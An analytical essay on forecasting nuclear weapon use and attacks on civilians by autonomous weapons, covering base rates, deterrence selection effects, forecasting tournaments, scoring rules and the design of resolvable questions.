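No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the risk of an attack is p each year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1−p)⁸¹. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent, so at the 95 per cent level the record rules out only higher yearly risks. A risk of 3.6 per cent a year would mean about a 52 per cent chance of at least one attack in the next 20 years. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year also fits the record, and would mean a chance of about 2 per cent.

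More waiting helps slowly. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent a year would take about 3,000 quiet years.

These figures assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect another's. Neither assumption is realistic, since the danger was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis than in a calm year. Some forecasters therefore count near-misses instead, but they have to guess how likely each one was to end in nuclear war. If ten near-misses each had a 1 per cent chance, the total risk was about 10 per cent, but at 5 per cent each it was about 40 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reports that participants in its 2022 tournament found such adjustments very subjective and noted that some near-misses may still be secret.

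A single year is a much weaker test. Forecasters quoted in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent. No nuclear war began, which was 99.65 per cent likely if the forecasters were right and 96.5 per cent likely if the true risk was ten times as high.

With so little feedback, experts can hold very different views without anyone proving them wrong. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters estimated how imaginary crises in 2029 would escalate. In one crisis with China, their figures implied chances of an all-out nuclear war ranging from about one in 11 to less than one in 800 billion billion, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude. Nuclear experts were no more or less pessimistic than the others.

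The record for AI weapons is far shorter. In March 2021 the United Nations reported what may have been the first use of a lethal autonomous drone, a Turkish-made Kargu-2 in Libya, though it is unclear whether a person was controlling it. Forecasters who start counting from that report have about five years without a known mass attack on civilians by autonomous weapons, which, by the same calculation, is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 45 per cent.

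### Deterrence and temptation

Researchers can collect more cases by studying every crisis in which one state threatened another, but this sample is biased because leaders choose whether to start a crisis.

The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third threatened to defend the target. They judged that the defender's threat worked in 34 of them. In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) argued that such data sets were unreliable. They accepted only ten of the cases as real tests and found at most two successes. Both pairs used essentially the same definition of success.

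Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explains how the results could differ so much. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down looks weak at home. Leaders hoping only for an easy gain therefore avoid challenging a country if they expect its defender to fight. Those who challenge it anyway have usually accepted the risk of war, so the defender's threat in the crisis is believable but unlikely to stop them. Lebow and Stein had kept the cases with the most serious threats, where, by this reasoning, threats fail most often.

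Suppose 100 governments would like to attack a neighbour, and 80 of them would give up if they met firm resistance. If the neighbour's ally looks weak, all 100 make demands. The ally then threatens war and 80 back down, so its threats succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the ally looks strong from the start, only the other 20 make demands, and none backs down when threatened. The strong ally's threats never succeed, although its reputation prevented 80 crises.

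Fearon finds this pattern in real crises. In 1914 Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilisation was believable and changed nothing. In the Venezuela crisis of 1902–03, German leaders had not expected American resistance. When President Theodore Roosevelt assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although he was far from certain to go to war.

The same bias would affect a list of drone attacks on civilians. The list would include Russia's attacks on people around Kherson, which Ukraine's own drones failed to deter. If fear of retaliation stopped another government from even planning such a campaign, there may be nothing to record. But counting every border without attacks as a success for deterrence would be just as misleading, because most governments have no wish to attack their neighbours' civilians. A fair test of restraint needs cases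 in which a government was tempted to attack, had the means and held back, and those are the cases governments are most likely to keep secret.

### Which history to compare with

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how frequently something has happened in similar cases. For military AI, they have to decide which cases count as similar.

None of the sixteen wars that Avey counted between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state included a nuclear attack. In Morrow's data on wars between states, at least one side broke the rules on chemical and biological weapons in 23 per cent of pairs of enemies, and the rules on aerial bombing in 75 per cent. Nobody has a reliable rate for drones. People study drones in the wars in Ukraine and Sudan partly because of attacks on civilians, so an estimate based on those wars would make such attacks seem almost certain and may be too high.

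Autonomous drones resemble gas in the horror they inspire, and bombers in their military value and in how easily an army can widen its targets step by step. A forecaster who gave bombing half the weight, gas 30 per cent and nuclear weapons 20 per cent would expect violations in about 44 per cent of wars. Swapping the weights for bombing and nuclear weapons would halve that to 22 per cent, and no data can settle which weights are right. These rates also include minor violations, so a forecast of mass killing would need a different count.

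Participants in the 2022 tournament had the same trouble with nuclear weapons alone. Some counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while others excluded the Second World War as exceptional and counted none. One team wrote that such choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Forecasters must also decide which countries to include. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined predictions from 1988 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Three of the 21 candidates (14 per cent) did so within 25 years. If the list had included all of the world's roughly 200 countries, even Iceland and Fiji, the rate would have been 1.5 per cent.

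### Forecasts that change the outcome and breaches nobody sees

The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this fear apparently led the United States to warn Moscow of the consequences. Russia then withdrew its troops across the Dnipro, and no encirclement took place.

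Nobody can tell whether the 50 per cent forecast was accurate or far too high. The warnings may have lowered the risk, or Putin may never have considered using the weapons. A forecast that leads someone to prevent the event can look like a false alarm afterwards. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts if it leads a government to loosen its own limits.

Secrecy can also make an overly optimistic forecast look accurate. Suppose four out of ten governments secretly break a promise not to let software approve attacks on people, and investigators discover two of the breaches. The public record will show that eight governments kept the promise, when only six did, and a forecast of 80 per cent will seem perfectly accurate.

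Even carefully written questions have this problem. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) asked about lethal attacks on people and used the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. But the answer depended on a statement by someone authorized to speak on the matter, so an attack the military kept secret would have counted as no attack. An administrator later cancelled the question, and nobody received a score.

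### Skill at forecasting capability and restraint

For his *Expert Political Judgment* project, psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting predictions from political experts. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields or, for outcomes such as changes of leader, better than a simple rule that assumed past rates would continue. Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular summary that the experts did no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, but the experts' predictions did become less accurate the further ahead they looked.

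Their long-range study used the Brier score to compare specialists with other forecasters on two topics. The score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

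One possible reason for the contrast is that a nuclear weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants and takes years, so specialists can follow its progress, while borders may depend more on what leaders decide in a crisis. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that scholars may predict crises quite well but will do little better than chance at predicting which of them become wars. Restraint in wartime is also a decision under pressure, so it may be one of the harder things to predict.

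Forecasters in Tetlock's study also overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons. Several of the candidates, such as Japan and Germany, could probably have built them but chose not to, so the forecasters may have expected too little restraint. One question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, points the other way. *Of the top 10 AI companies* (Anthony, 2018) asked how many of the ten would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons. The combined estimate of 96 forecasters was 6.23, but only two did. The question was about companies' promises, so it is only loosely related to what armies do in war.

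The largest recent test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It had 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier contests. Superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. The four nuclear experts who answered gave 4.5 per cent.

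When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group did better than a rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters who had been accurate so far were no more or less worried than others about long-term risks, so their record gives little help in deciding whose fears to trust.

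The scores on nuclear use show how little such a test reveals. Superforecasters gave a 1.5 per cent chance of a nuclear attack of that size by 2024, and a small group of specialists in catastrophic risk gave 3.3 per cent. No attack came, so their forecasts scored 0.0002 and 0.0011, both nearly perfect, though a forecast of zero would have scored even better.

Longer forecasts will take decades to check. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045.

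Forecasts of AI's abilities are much easier to score than forecasts of restraint, and recent ones have mostly been too cautious. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, while AI experts had done better and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

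Some forecasts were closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent, but the median for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. A few forecasters expected more progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their own scenario of very fast development. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

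These records say nothing directly about restraint, but they do bear on the risk of an attack:

P(attack) = P(able to attack) × P(attack | able to attack)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an armed group will be able to launch a large autonomous attack by 2030, and a 5 per cent chance that it will do so if it can. The risk of an attack is then 1 per cent. If the group's true chance of having the ability is 60 per cent, the risk is 3 per cent, even though the forecaster judged the group's intentions correctly. A forecaster can also be right about AI's progress and misjudge the group's intentions.

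AI may soon make forecasts easy to produce. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best AI systems, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters but now thinks it is close. Such systems could update forecasts for hundreds of governments and armed groups every day, but they would have the same few cases of wartime restraint to learn from.

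### Turning "they will hold back" into a question

Few existing forecasting questions address AI attacks on civilians. On Metaculus, a user called Wombat asked *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* The combined estimate was 68 per cent with 53 forecasters, and later 80 per cent with 59. Because the question excludes military conflicts, it is mainly about terrorists, criminals and governments in peacetime. The answer depends on both ability and intent, so a high estimate could mean that forecasters expect little restraint or only that they expect the weapons to spread.

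Other forecasting questions cover only part of the problem. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that the United States would join a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by the end of 2030. In Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field* (2025), the median forecast from 17 people was that the first major economy would field fully autonomous lethal weapons in May 2031, but an army could field such weapons without ever aiming them at civilians.

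"Adversaries will hold back" is too vague to score. The table turns it into a question about one army.

| Part | A version that people could score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Russian forces in Ukraine | Other armies, and armed groups |
| Act | Attacks directed at civilians with weapons that select and attack targets without further human action | Piloted drones, and strikes that officers approve on a program's advice |
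| Threshold | At least 50 civilians killed in total | Attacks that injure people or drive them from their homes |
| Date | From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 | Attacks after armies have had longer to prepare |
| Judge | The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, in a report published by the end of 2029 | Attacks that the Commission cannot investigate or attribute |

The question should also specify what happens if the Commission loses its mandate. Cancelling the question would be fairest, because counting it as "no" would reward a government for obstructing the investigation.

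The forecast depends heavily on who judges the outcome. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Russian forces carry out such attacks, and a 30 per cent chance that the Commission could then prove that no person had chosen the targets. Ignoring false findings, the chance of a "yes" is only 6 per cent. A forecaster who answers 6 per cent is predicting what the Commission will report, and it would be a mistake to read that as a 94 per cent chance of restraint, when the chance in this example is 80 per cent.

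Two companion questions would help to interpret a "no". The first is whether Russian forces used autonomous weapons against any target at all. If they did not, the "no" may reflect inability. The second is how many civilians were killed by piloted drones in the same period, since commanders with enough pilots may not need autonomous weapons.

People in Moscow or Tehran could ask the same question about Ukrainian or American forces, but the answers would not be directly comparable. The Commission has no access to Russian-occupied territory, so it would be less likely to confirm a Ukrainian attack there.

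Forecasters would still learn very little from one question about one army. Asking it about 20 armies and armed groups every year would produce 100 answers in five years. Many of the answers would be related, but forecasters would begin to learn whether events they give a 5 per cent chance happen about one time in twenty.

### Earlier signs

Forecasters can revise their estimates before any attack takes place. The most useful signs are events that are much more common before an attack than when no attack follows.

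| Sign | Effect on the chance of an attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The government claims the land, or the war becomes one of attrition | Raises it | States have attacked civilians more often in such wars |
| The army tests drones that find people without a pilot | Raises it | Inability may soon stop being a barrier |
| Attacks on civilians by piloted drones bring no penalty | Raises it | Commanders learn what they can get away with |
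| The army cuts the staff who check targets | Raises it, mainly for reckless attacks | Fewer people can catch an error or object |
| Courts punish the army's own soldiers for killing civilians | Lowers it | A government planning such attacks would have little reason to allow this |
| The army lets outsiders examine its strike records | Lowers it | Hiding a deliberate campaign becomes harder |
| Suppliers withhold drone parts after a violation | Lowers it | The army loses both equipment and the hope of avoiding a penalty |
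| The other side learns to shoot down most drones | Lowers it, but not through restraint | An attack would achieve less |

Whether states meet diplomatic deadlines is weaker evidence of whether they will spare civilians. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). States are about to miss that date, but governments with quite different intentions towards civilians contributed to the delay.

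Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should move an estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5 per cent chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 19. If a sign is three times as common before attacks as at other times, the odds become 3 to 19, or a chance of about 14 per cent. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 32 per cent if the two were independent, but often they are not. If an army cuts the staff who check targets and then spends less time on each target, both changes may result from a single order. A forecaster who tripled the odds for each change would then be counting the same evidence twice.
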